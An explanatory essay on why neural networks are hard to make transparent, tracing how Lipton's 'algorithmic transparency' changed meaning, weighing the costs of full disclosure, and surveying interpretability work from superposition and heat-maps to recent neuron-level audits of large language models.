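# Why neural networks lack algorithmic transparency, and what full disclosure would cost

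## The claim that neural networks cannot be algorithmically transparent

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure sets by working through examples. Companies and public bodies use such programs to recognise faces, translate and write text, read medical scans and score loan applications. In a conventional program, a second programmer can usually read the rules that the first one wrote, but a neural network has no such rules. Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make these systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Several writers in the field hold that neural networks cannot have "algorithmic transparency", and some add that fully disclosing a system would do harm anyway. Both arguments are common, and the term "algorithmic transparency" has changed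 meaning as they spread.

### Networks, weights, training and inference

The building block of a network is the neuron, a very small calculation. Frank Rosenblatt described an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. It takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each one by a number (its weight), adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold t. For two inputs the rule is:

output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, otherwise output 0

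If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the neuron computes a logical AND, meaning it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the same neuron compute OR, with no change to its wiring. In a large network, too, the weights (a term that usually includes thresholds) determine what the program does.

Modern networks arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. They also replace the all-or-nothing threshold with functions that can return any number in a range. The network's inputs may be the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and its outputs a score for each possible label. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that older models such as spam filters had hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, while language and vision models have millions or billions.

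Training is the procedure that sets the weights. Developers usually start from random values and a big collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. (For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next.) The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, which yields a single number, the error E. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates for each weight w how E would change if w rose slightly. Dam, Tran and Ghose (2018), in *Explainable Software Analytics*, describe this as a signal that runs from the labels back through the network and assigns credit to each neuron. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

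new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this for each batch, often going through the whole collection several times. If we picture the error as a height above each possible combination of weights, the heights form the error surface, and training amounts to walking downhill on it.

Inference happens after training. The weights stay fixed, and the program takes a new input and computes an output layer by layer. Developers hope the network will generalise, meaning that it will perform well on inputs that were not used in training. A machine learning system therefore involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces, and much of the confusion over transparency comes from treating them as one.

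### The argument in the 2020 review

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) classified about 350 papers on explainability. They conclude that algorithmic transparency is not possible in neural networks because experts can neither understand the inferential process (the steps from input to output) nor prove that the models "work correctly on new, unseen observations". They attribute this whole judgement to Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher.

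They also write of a "current incapacity of experts", meaning that in 2020 nobody could understand a network or prove things about one. Nothing in the passage shows that either is mathematically impossible, so later research can weaken the claim, for some networks and some properties before others.

Vilone and Longo warn that transparency can also be dangerous. They argue that if the law or a customer requires data and models to be fully visible to end users, this prevents the creation of intellectual property and slows the development of new technology. The data may contain personal information, and publishing it would invade people's privacy. Showing more information might also lead researchers to optimise a model for particular instances at the expense of its performance on everything else.

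The grounds for the claim concern what experts can understand and prove about a network, whereas the costs concern what an organisation publishes. A company can post every weight of a network online without anyone learning why it produces a given answer, and a bank can fully understand a ten-variable scoring formula that it keeps secret. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) makes the same distinction at the outset, setting aside the opacity that arises when a government or company conceals information in order to study the kind that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". The costs in the review therefore count against full visibility, meaning the release of code, weights and training data to everyone, but not against understanding a network, which its developer could in principle do without publishing anything.

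### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. Lipton first separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information about an output after the fact without necessarily revealing how the model works. Lipton then divided transparency into three levels. Vilone and Longo cite the 2018 magazine version of the paper, which describes these levels in almost the same words.

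Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. Lipton doesn't define "reasonable" but thinks human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. By this standard, models can't be divided into clear ones and black boxes by type alone, because a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) can be so deep, or a linear model can have so many variables, that a compact neural network is easier to follow.

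Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns that even these explanations can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

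Algorithmic transparency, the third level, applies to the training algorithm. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, "even for previously unseen datasets". This might give some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself automatically as fresh data arrive. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Its training methods plainly work, Lipton writes, but "we don't understand how they work", and at present nobody can promise beforehand that they will succeed on a new problem. (Lipton adds that humans are not transparent in any of these ways either.)

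### How the third level changed its meaning

The two texts differ in what they say experts fail to understand and in what they mean by "unseen". Lipton says experts do not understand the optimisation procedures that set the weights. Vilone and Longo say experts do not understand the inferential process of the trained model, which Lipton's scheme places under simulatability and decomposability. Lipton's "unseen" refers to whole datasets and problems on which someone might run the training, whereas Vilone and Longo's refers to single observations given to a model that is already trained.

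Suppose a hospital buys software that trains networks to find tumours in scans. Lipton's question about this software is whether anyone can prove in advance that training will settle on one solution when the hospital runs it on its own archive, which the vendor has never seen. The question in the review is whether the trained network will give the right answer for the next patient's scan.

Proving that training finds the best fit to the data does not prove that the trained model behaves correctly, or vice versa. Lipton recounts a case, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model for triage would have led to less treatment for them. Even a proof that training had found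 the unique best fit would not have revealed this problem, because the fit was not at fault. Conversely, someone could pick the weights of the AND neuron at random until they worked, and checking its four possible inputs would still prove it correct.

The two versions therefore need different evidence. Theorems about optimisation bear on Lipton's claim. Experiments on the internals of trained networks bear on whether experts understand the inferential process. Showing that a model is correct on new observations requires a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct, and a proof that this particular model meets it. Progress on any one of these might not advance the others.

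The shift has some basis in Lipton's own earlier writing, so it would be unfair to blame it on careless reading in Dublin. In a KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Lipton had included in the algorithm-level idea some advance knowledge of how certain it is that a model will generalise to unseen examples. This was knowledge about a learning method, not a proof about a finished model. Lipton also remarked there that end users mostly want to know what is happening in the model and care less about the algorithm behind it. The label may have drifted partly because readers attached it to what they wanted.

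By 2019, both senses appeared in a single entry of a large survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The entry defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input data to any given output. The next sentence begins "Put it differently" and turns to the error surface of linear models, as though this were the same idea. Vilone and Longo also mix the two senses. In their table of definitions, they define algorithmic transparency as confidence that a *learning algorithm* will behave "sensibly" in general, but their argument about neural networks concerns the trained model. One of the two sources they cite for the definition is the paper by Dam and colleagues, who simply name the learning algorithm as the third place where transparency can occur.

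Later writers have mostly adopted the wider sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines the third level as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output, and *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) gives much the same definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires an open mathematical process from input to output, and gives as an example k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new input by looking up the most similar stored examples. This method hardly trains at all, so Lipton's question about convergence barely applies to it. The narrower sense still appears occasionally. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) describes algorithmically transparent models as those whose training one can investigate mathematically.

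The change affects whether the levels of transparency are nested. The 2019 and 2025 surveys both treat them that way, so any model a person can simulate also counts as algorithmically transparent. This is reasonable in the wider sense, since someone who can work through the whole model can see how it reaches its output. But it doesn't hold in Lipton's sense, because a network with two weights is easy to simulate, yet its training procedure may not be guaranteed to reach the same weights again.

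### Where the costs come from

Vilone and Longo cite one paper on the dangers of transparency, Adrian Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017). It covers less than their review suggests, and in a narrower setting, since the relevant passage is about governments. Weller starts from COMPAS, a privately owned system that helps American judges predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and from a Bulgarian law requiring much government software to be open source. He then considers the extreme case in which all algorithms and all data are available to everyone, and raises concerns about gaming, intellectual property and privacy.

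Gaming means that people who know the rules can adjust their behaviour to suit them. Vilone and Longo leave it out, though it is perhaps the easiest of the concerns to illustrate. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, an input to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not change their ability to repay.

Weller wrote that full openness "removes incentives" to develop intellectual property. An expanded version, *Transparency*, softened this to "reduces incentives", while the review strengthened it to "prevents the creation". The review follows Weller more closely on privacy, although Weller's concern extended beyond the contents of datasets. A single user may want their data kept private and also want an explanation of how the system that uses it works. Relationships such as that of doctor and patient depend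 on keeping some things confidential, and Weller advises releasing private information only to a partner one already trusts.

The remaining cost, that displayed examples tempt a researcher to tune a model to them, does not appear in Weller's 2017 paper or in the expanded version's discussion of government systems. The closest point in that discussion is gaming, in which people adapt to the system that judges them, whereas the review describes a developer adapting the system to the examples. Dam and colleagues come nearer when they warn that good test results may not last in use, because the designer already knows the test data and cannot know the future data, but they do not connect this with disclosure. The point may well be sound, but it needs its own evidence and cannot be attributed to Weller.

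Weller's 2017 paper lists eight types of transparency, which differ in audience and purpose, and does not argue against transparency in general. A developer wants to debug a system, a rejected applicant wants to challenge one decision, and a regulator wants to trace what happened before a crash. None of these purposes obviously requires disclosing everything to everyone, and the concerns about full openness apply only to that case.

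### Kinds of transparency, kinds of opacity

Lipton's levels describe what a person might understand about a model. But a working system is also code running on a machine, and studying the model would not reveal every fault in the code or the machine. Creel, a philosopher of science, therefore distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of the code and of the run.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Creel's example of its absence comes from cosmology, where scientists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors the field had not known about. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example,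 cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the source code would not reveal this. Creel puts biased input in the same category, such as arrest records used to score the risk of reoffending. Having one of these forms of knowledge does not guarantee the others.

A person with a neural network's weights and an input could trace the response of each neuron, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense would know how the code realises the algorithm. Creel argues that they would still not understand how the learned algorithm produces its classification, so functional transparency is missing. Publishing code, weights and data therefore provides the material for structural and run transparency but may not provide functional transparency. Creel notes that Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" covers only the algorithm that guides learning, whereas functional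 transparency also covers the learned algorithm.

Søgaard draws this same distinction within the functional kind. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor can likewise explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

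To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes models that everyone regards as clear, such as a small decision tree, and adds one typical property of neural networks at a time. Size makes models opaque, but nonlinearity does not, since small decision trees are already nonlinear and people follow them easily. A reader can accept that four positive words outweigh two negative ones in a short film review, but as reviews and word lists grow, the reasons soon exceed what anyone can hold in mind. Training-opacity comes from incremental training, in which weights change batch by batch and the outcome depends on the order of the batches. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque for this reason, while some very large models are not, because each of their parameters is a simple statistic computed directly from the data.

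Søgaard argues from worked examples, not experiments, and concedes there is no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. The definitions are also limited by the phrase "upon inspection", since they cover what an expert can tell by looking at a model and leave open how much that expert could learn with better tools.

Training-opacity is close to Lipton's third level, but Lipton wants a guarantee before training starts, while Søgaard asks for an account of how training went. The two requirements overlap when an algorithm provably reaches the same result whatever the order of the data, as one incremental method for building decision trees does. Søgaard argues that the training history no longer matters in that case. Neither requirement covers correctness on new observations, which is the other half of the review's argument. A doctor may see exactly why a small decision tree gives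 its diagnosis and still see that the diagnosis is wrong.

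## Why following every calculation does not explain an answer

A neural network's developers can look up every weight and print every number it computes. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. Training then sets the network's millions of weights. Although researchers have a complete description of the trained network, Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to its weights and operations.

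### A network of three neurons

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. They feed two neurons, h₁ and h₂, whose outputs feed a third, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The function max(0, ·) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Engineers call it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is very common in real networks. Textbooks call h₁ and h₂ hidden neurons because they lie between the input and the output. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the same weights, which they take from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. There are only four possible inputs:

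| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A single threshold neuron can compute AND and OR but not XOR. Giving 0 for the input (0,0) requires a threshold t of at least 0. Giving 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) requires both w₁ and w₂ to exceed t, so their sum must exceed 2t and therefore also t. But giving 0 for (1,1) requires that sum not to exceed t. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert with proving this limit in 1969.

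Each part of the larger network is easy to describe. The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ responds only when both are on, and the output neuron subtracts 2 from the count in that case. But no single weight encodes the rule "exactly one of the two". The −2 comes closest, but its effect depends on all the other weights. Changing it to −1 makes the network compute OR, and changing it to 0 makes the network just count.

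Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. Doubling every number inside h₂ and replacing the −2 with −1 leaves the output unchanged for every input, and so does swapping the two hidden neurons along with their weights. Søgaard notes that a layer with ten parameters has more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings, so it can be hard even to tell whether two networks compute the same function.

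The hidden layer also discards information. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both produce the hidden values (1,0), so the later calculations are identical for both. This merging makes the output neuron's task possible, because a straight line can now separate the cases that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

### From three neurons to 32 billion weights

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes a rule of thumb that engineers use to estimate the work: each weight takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), has about 32 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second,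 without sleep, would need roughly 2,000 years to process a single token.

This is an underestimate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the rule omits some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. The same paper cites usage data from late 2025 in which an average request had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response. At one operation a second, a request of that length would take 12 million years. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about an eleventh as many as a fully active 32-billion-weight model, but one token would still take more than 180 years.

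Anyone can work through the three-neuron network in under a minute, but 2,000 years is about a billion minutes. Lipton's simulatability requires a person to finish in "reasonable time", and no plausible reading of that phrase includes 2,000 years. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, quotes Beisbart and Räz as saying that humans cannot follow the computations of these networks "within reasonable time".

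But a calculation is not mysterious just because it is long. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the Four Colour Theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no human can check the whole proof by hand. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that the program was still transparent, because Appel and Haken knew exactly what it was doing at every moment. It might be looking for a colouring of case 734, for example, the same way they would have. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to judge whether such cases can be coloured. An observer might be able to tell which case the network was processing, but not how it was assessing that case.

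Appel and Haken's program has a short description that covers every step, but nobody has one for the network. Lillicrap and Kording use the term compressibility for having such a short description, and they regard it as necessary for understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Researchers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but by 2019 they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even those smaller networks.

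Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the difficulty comes from the world the networks learn about. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), however, calls it reasonable to expect something more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values, although a satisfying description may not exist for every network.

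Both views could be right, because a description can be much shorter than the full list and still be far too long to read. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance. If this worked on Qwen3-32B, 1.6 billion weights would remain.

### Five suspected sources of opacity

Size is only one of the properties that writers have blamed. Søgaard examines five:

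- size, meaning the number of parameters
- continuity, meaning that the network works with smoothly varying quantities instead of distinct symbols
- nonlinearity, meaning that outputs do not change in fixed proportion to inputs
- instrumentality, meaning that the network relies on parts, such as hidden neurons, with no defined meaning
- incrementality, meaning that training proceeds batch by batch

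In the test described earlier, a small, clear model stays clear when continuity is added. People can easily follow a rule that applies to anyone above a certain height and age, although both quantities are continuous. They can also follow a small naive Bayes classifier, a standard method that combines probabilities.

Nonlinearity is familiar from simple tax systems, where a rate applies only above a threshold. Søgaard chains two such rules to show that they remain readable in sequence. If x is over 30, f is 3x + 4, and otherwise f is x. Then if f is over 15, the result is 4f + 3, and otherwise it is x. Together they give three straight lines: x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A long chain would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its size.

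The argument about instrumentality is similar. A hidden neuron combines its inputs, but mass is also a combination, volume multiplied by density, and physicists use it to compute momentum without finding it obscure. Combinations become hard to name when they involve many variables in complicated ways, so the difficulty again comes from size.

Even in combination, these properties need not make a network opaque. The three-neuron network accepts fractions, is nonlinear and contains hidden neurons whose meaning nobody assigned beforehand, yet a reader can understand it in a few minutes. Søgaard writes that the literature seems to contain no small model whose inferences are opaque, whatever its other properties, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exist.

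Incrementality, the source of training-opacity, does not make a finished network harder to read. To show this, Søgaard imagines two identical networks, one that got its weights through training and another that got them by luck when the program set its random starting values. Because the networks are identical, they must be equally hard to read. Similarly, the textbook's three-neuron network has weights chosen by hand, and it would be no harder to follow if a training program had found them.

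Even a complete record of training might not make the training clear. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) ask why the weights evolve as they do during training, which is a wider question than how the data produced them. They trace the difficulty to three properties of training: its sensitivity to the starting weights, the feedback involved in repeated updates, and its sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their conclusion concerns the learning process, and a finished network could still turn out to be readable.

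That leaves size as the source of opacity in inference. But the number of parameters is a rough measure of size because, as Søgaard acknowledges, one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. The analysis also covers only whether each property is *sufficient* for opacity, so it does not rule out that nonlinearity has an effect.

The philosopher Zerilli argued that a large linear model remains intelligible piece by piece, even when nobody can understand the whole model at once. Søgaard replies that people can follow many nonlinear rules, such as one that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Søgaard adds that networks can generally be rewritten as decision trees, so if networks are always unintelligible, trees should be too.

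This reply works for small models, but Zerilli has a point about large ones. In a linear model, raising one input by 1 has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so a patient reader can study a million weights one at a time. In the three-neuron network, switching x₁ on raises the output if x₂ is off and lowers it if x₂ is on. This is easy to keep track of with two inputs, but nobody can check all the combinations of thousands, and studying the weights one at a time no longer works.

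### Superposition

Neurons may be a better unit to study than weights, which are too numerous and interdependent to read one at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that people could reason about a network without holding all of it in their heads if its internal values broke down into features that could be understood separately. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In an ideal network, each neuron would correspond to one feature, and researchers could simply label the neurons.

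Elhage and colleagues found some neurons in image models that each respond to one kind of thing, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a single neuron can react to city names in one context and to fragments of computer code or date formats in another.

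For some years the usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron outputs. With n neurons, only n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

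Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

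The pentagon's geometry shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, cos 72° (about 0.31) along each neighbouring direction, and about −0.81 along each of the other two. The function max(0, ·) removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31s as well. But if the two features on either side of a third are present together, the reading along the third's direction is about 0.62 even though that feature is absent. This seldom happens when features are rare, so the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses in errors.

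Suppose the two numbers are the outputs of two neurons and one feature points along the first neuron's axis. The first neuron then responds to all five features, positively to three of them and negatively to two. Someone who sees only this neuron's output of 0.31 cannot tell whether the feature on its axis is weakly present or one of the neighbouring features is fully present. Labelling neurons would be the wrong method for such a network, but someone who knew the features' directions could still find them.

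These experiments show that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not how common it is in large ones. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to large networks, and other researchers have since disputed how much real neurons mix unrelated concepts.

### Heat-maps

Some methods identify only which parts of the input mattered, without explaining the network's internals. The review by Vilone and Longo presents heat-maps as one way around networks' lack of transparency. The method runs backwards through the layers, as training does, but calculates how the output would change if each *input*, rather than each weight, rose slightly. For a photograph, this gives a number for every pixel, and software colours each pixel according to its number.

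For the three-neuron network and the input (1,1), the calculation is short. Both hidden neurons are active, so a small rise in either input raises h₁ and h₂ by the same amount:

∂y/∂x₁ = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1

∂y/∂x₂ = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1

A heat-map would give both inputs the same colour, correctly indicating that they matter equally and that raising either a little would lower the output. We can also use it to predict correctly that switching one input off raises the output from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, switching both off should raise the output to 2, but the table shows that it is 0.

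The rule can't be identified from the heat-map either. Another network, y = 1 − h₂, outputs 1 unless both inputs are on. For (1,1), it also outputs 0, and both derivatives are −1. A person who had only the answer and the heat-map for this input could not tell the two networks apart, although they give opposite answers for (0,0).

Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The small network's map can also change sharply if we allow fractional inputs. At (0.5, 0.4) the sum of the inputs is below 1, so h₂ is inactive and both derivatives are +1. At (0.5, 0.6) h₂ is active and both derivatives are −1, although the output is 0.9 at both points. Software that colours inputs by the size of the derivative and ignores its sign would draw the same map for both points.

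Søgaard describes such a map as a tiny linear model that stands in for the network, with one number for each input. It is easy to grasp because it leaves so much out, much as a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* must drop most of the story and a half-page summary must drop still more. Søgaard also cites research in which existing maps proved unreliable as approximations. (Vilone and Longo also mention additive models, which sum a separate function of each input and are easier to read, but no such sum can compute "exactly one of the two" without an extra term for the pair.)

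A partial explanation can still be a good clue. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes how mathematicians looked for a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Derivatives like those behind heat-maps then showed that the predictions depended mainly on three measurements, which the mathematicians used to formulate a conjecture. They didn't need to know how the network reached its predictions, because they didn't use the network to justify the result.

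### Open arithmetic, missing meaning

Duede also holds, as several other philosophers do, that a network is mathematically "fully transparent", since anyone with access can inspect all its weights, but "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that people cannot in general read its formula as a statement about the thing it models. Duede contrasts this with linear regression, where each variable stands for something observed, so a person can read off how much a prediction rises with income, for example. A network's hidden neurons have no labels saying what they stand for.

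The three-neuron network is an exception because its hidden neurons have readable meanings. Neuron h₁ gives the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ indicates whether both are on. Semantic unintelligibility is therefore not inherent to neural networks, and Duede allows for such exceptions with the qualifiers "largely" and "in general".

However, a reader needs to know both the weights and what the inputs stand for to interpret the network's output. If the inputs record whether a patient takes each of two drugs, the network identifies patients who take exactly one of them. If they record the positions of two switches on a staircase, the same arithmetic can indicate whether the lamp is lit.

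The reading "exactly one of the two" also holds only for inputs of 0 and 1. For (0.5, 0.5) the network outputs 1, although neither input is fully on, and for (2, 1) it outputs −1. Anyone can check the description against all four combinations of 0 and 1, and for a network this small one can even prove limits on the output across a range of fractions. Nobody can check a description of an image model against every possible photograph. When a researcher reports that a neuron in such a model detects dogs' snouts, the label is based on a sample of pictures, and the neuron may respond quite differently to others.

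## How much of a large network researchers can explain today

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Its early measurements on language models were discouraging. In 2023, a project at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons in another, then scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the project. That same year, Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

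Superposition seemed to explain these results, and much of the field stopped trying to read neurons directly. Researchers instead trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. The second network learns by trying to rebuild the original activity from that list. Researchers then label the features. But they are studying an approximation of the layer's activity, and whatever the second network fails to rebuild goes unexplained.

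By late 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in a modern language model had one main job. Newer designs and better tools explain part of the difference from 2023, but researchers have also changed what they count as understanding a neuron.

### An old image model, retrained

Early interpretability researchers used InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, as their standard test case. They could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the model with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. The new version was no larger and used the same training data, but Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

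The retrained model had no more neurons than the original and learned from the same photographs, so superposition caused by a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain the original's incoherence. Cammarata attributes it to design faults that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, for example, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

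"Easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement, though anyone can browse the retrained model online. The essay is informal and describes its thesis as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata also retracts an example that had helped persuade the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure. Another famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

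Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and, during training, comes to detect others, each related to what it already detected. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they too were expanding to related features.

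The best way to study a network depends on which of the two accounts is right. If it is superposition, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn almost nothing from seeing which features share a neuron, and they need a second model to separate them. If it is recursive generalisation, the grouping is informative and researchers can study the network directly. But a chain of related steps can still end far from where it began, so a person who sees the "diy" neuron respond must still find out which of its features was responsible.

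Superposition occurred in the tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, which packed unrelated features together. The essay doesn't refute this, but Cammarata disputes that superposition explains the muddled neurons found in real image and language models.

### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. The hidden neurons in the three-neuron network described earlier never output a negative number. Those in many recent language models can, because each one multiplies two quantities that it computes from its input, a gate g and a second value u:

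activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When g is far below 0, SiLU(g) is close to 0, so the neuron is nearly off whatever u is. When g is well above 0, SiLU(g) is positive, so the activation has the same sign as u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A positive activation pushes the stream in the direction w, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. Because these pushes can have quite different effects, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate poles.

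In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Each neuron's role looks narrower if the researcher counts only strong activations. The percentages also depend on what the researcher counts as a single role, for example whether responding to closely related idioms in two languages is one role or two.

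The tools introduce their own errors. The software looked only at the text before each activation, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considers no single score very important, and kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without it.

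Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if they have little effect on the model's output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

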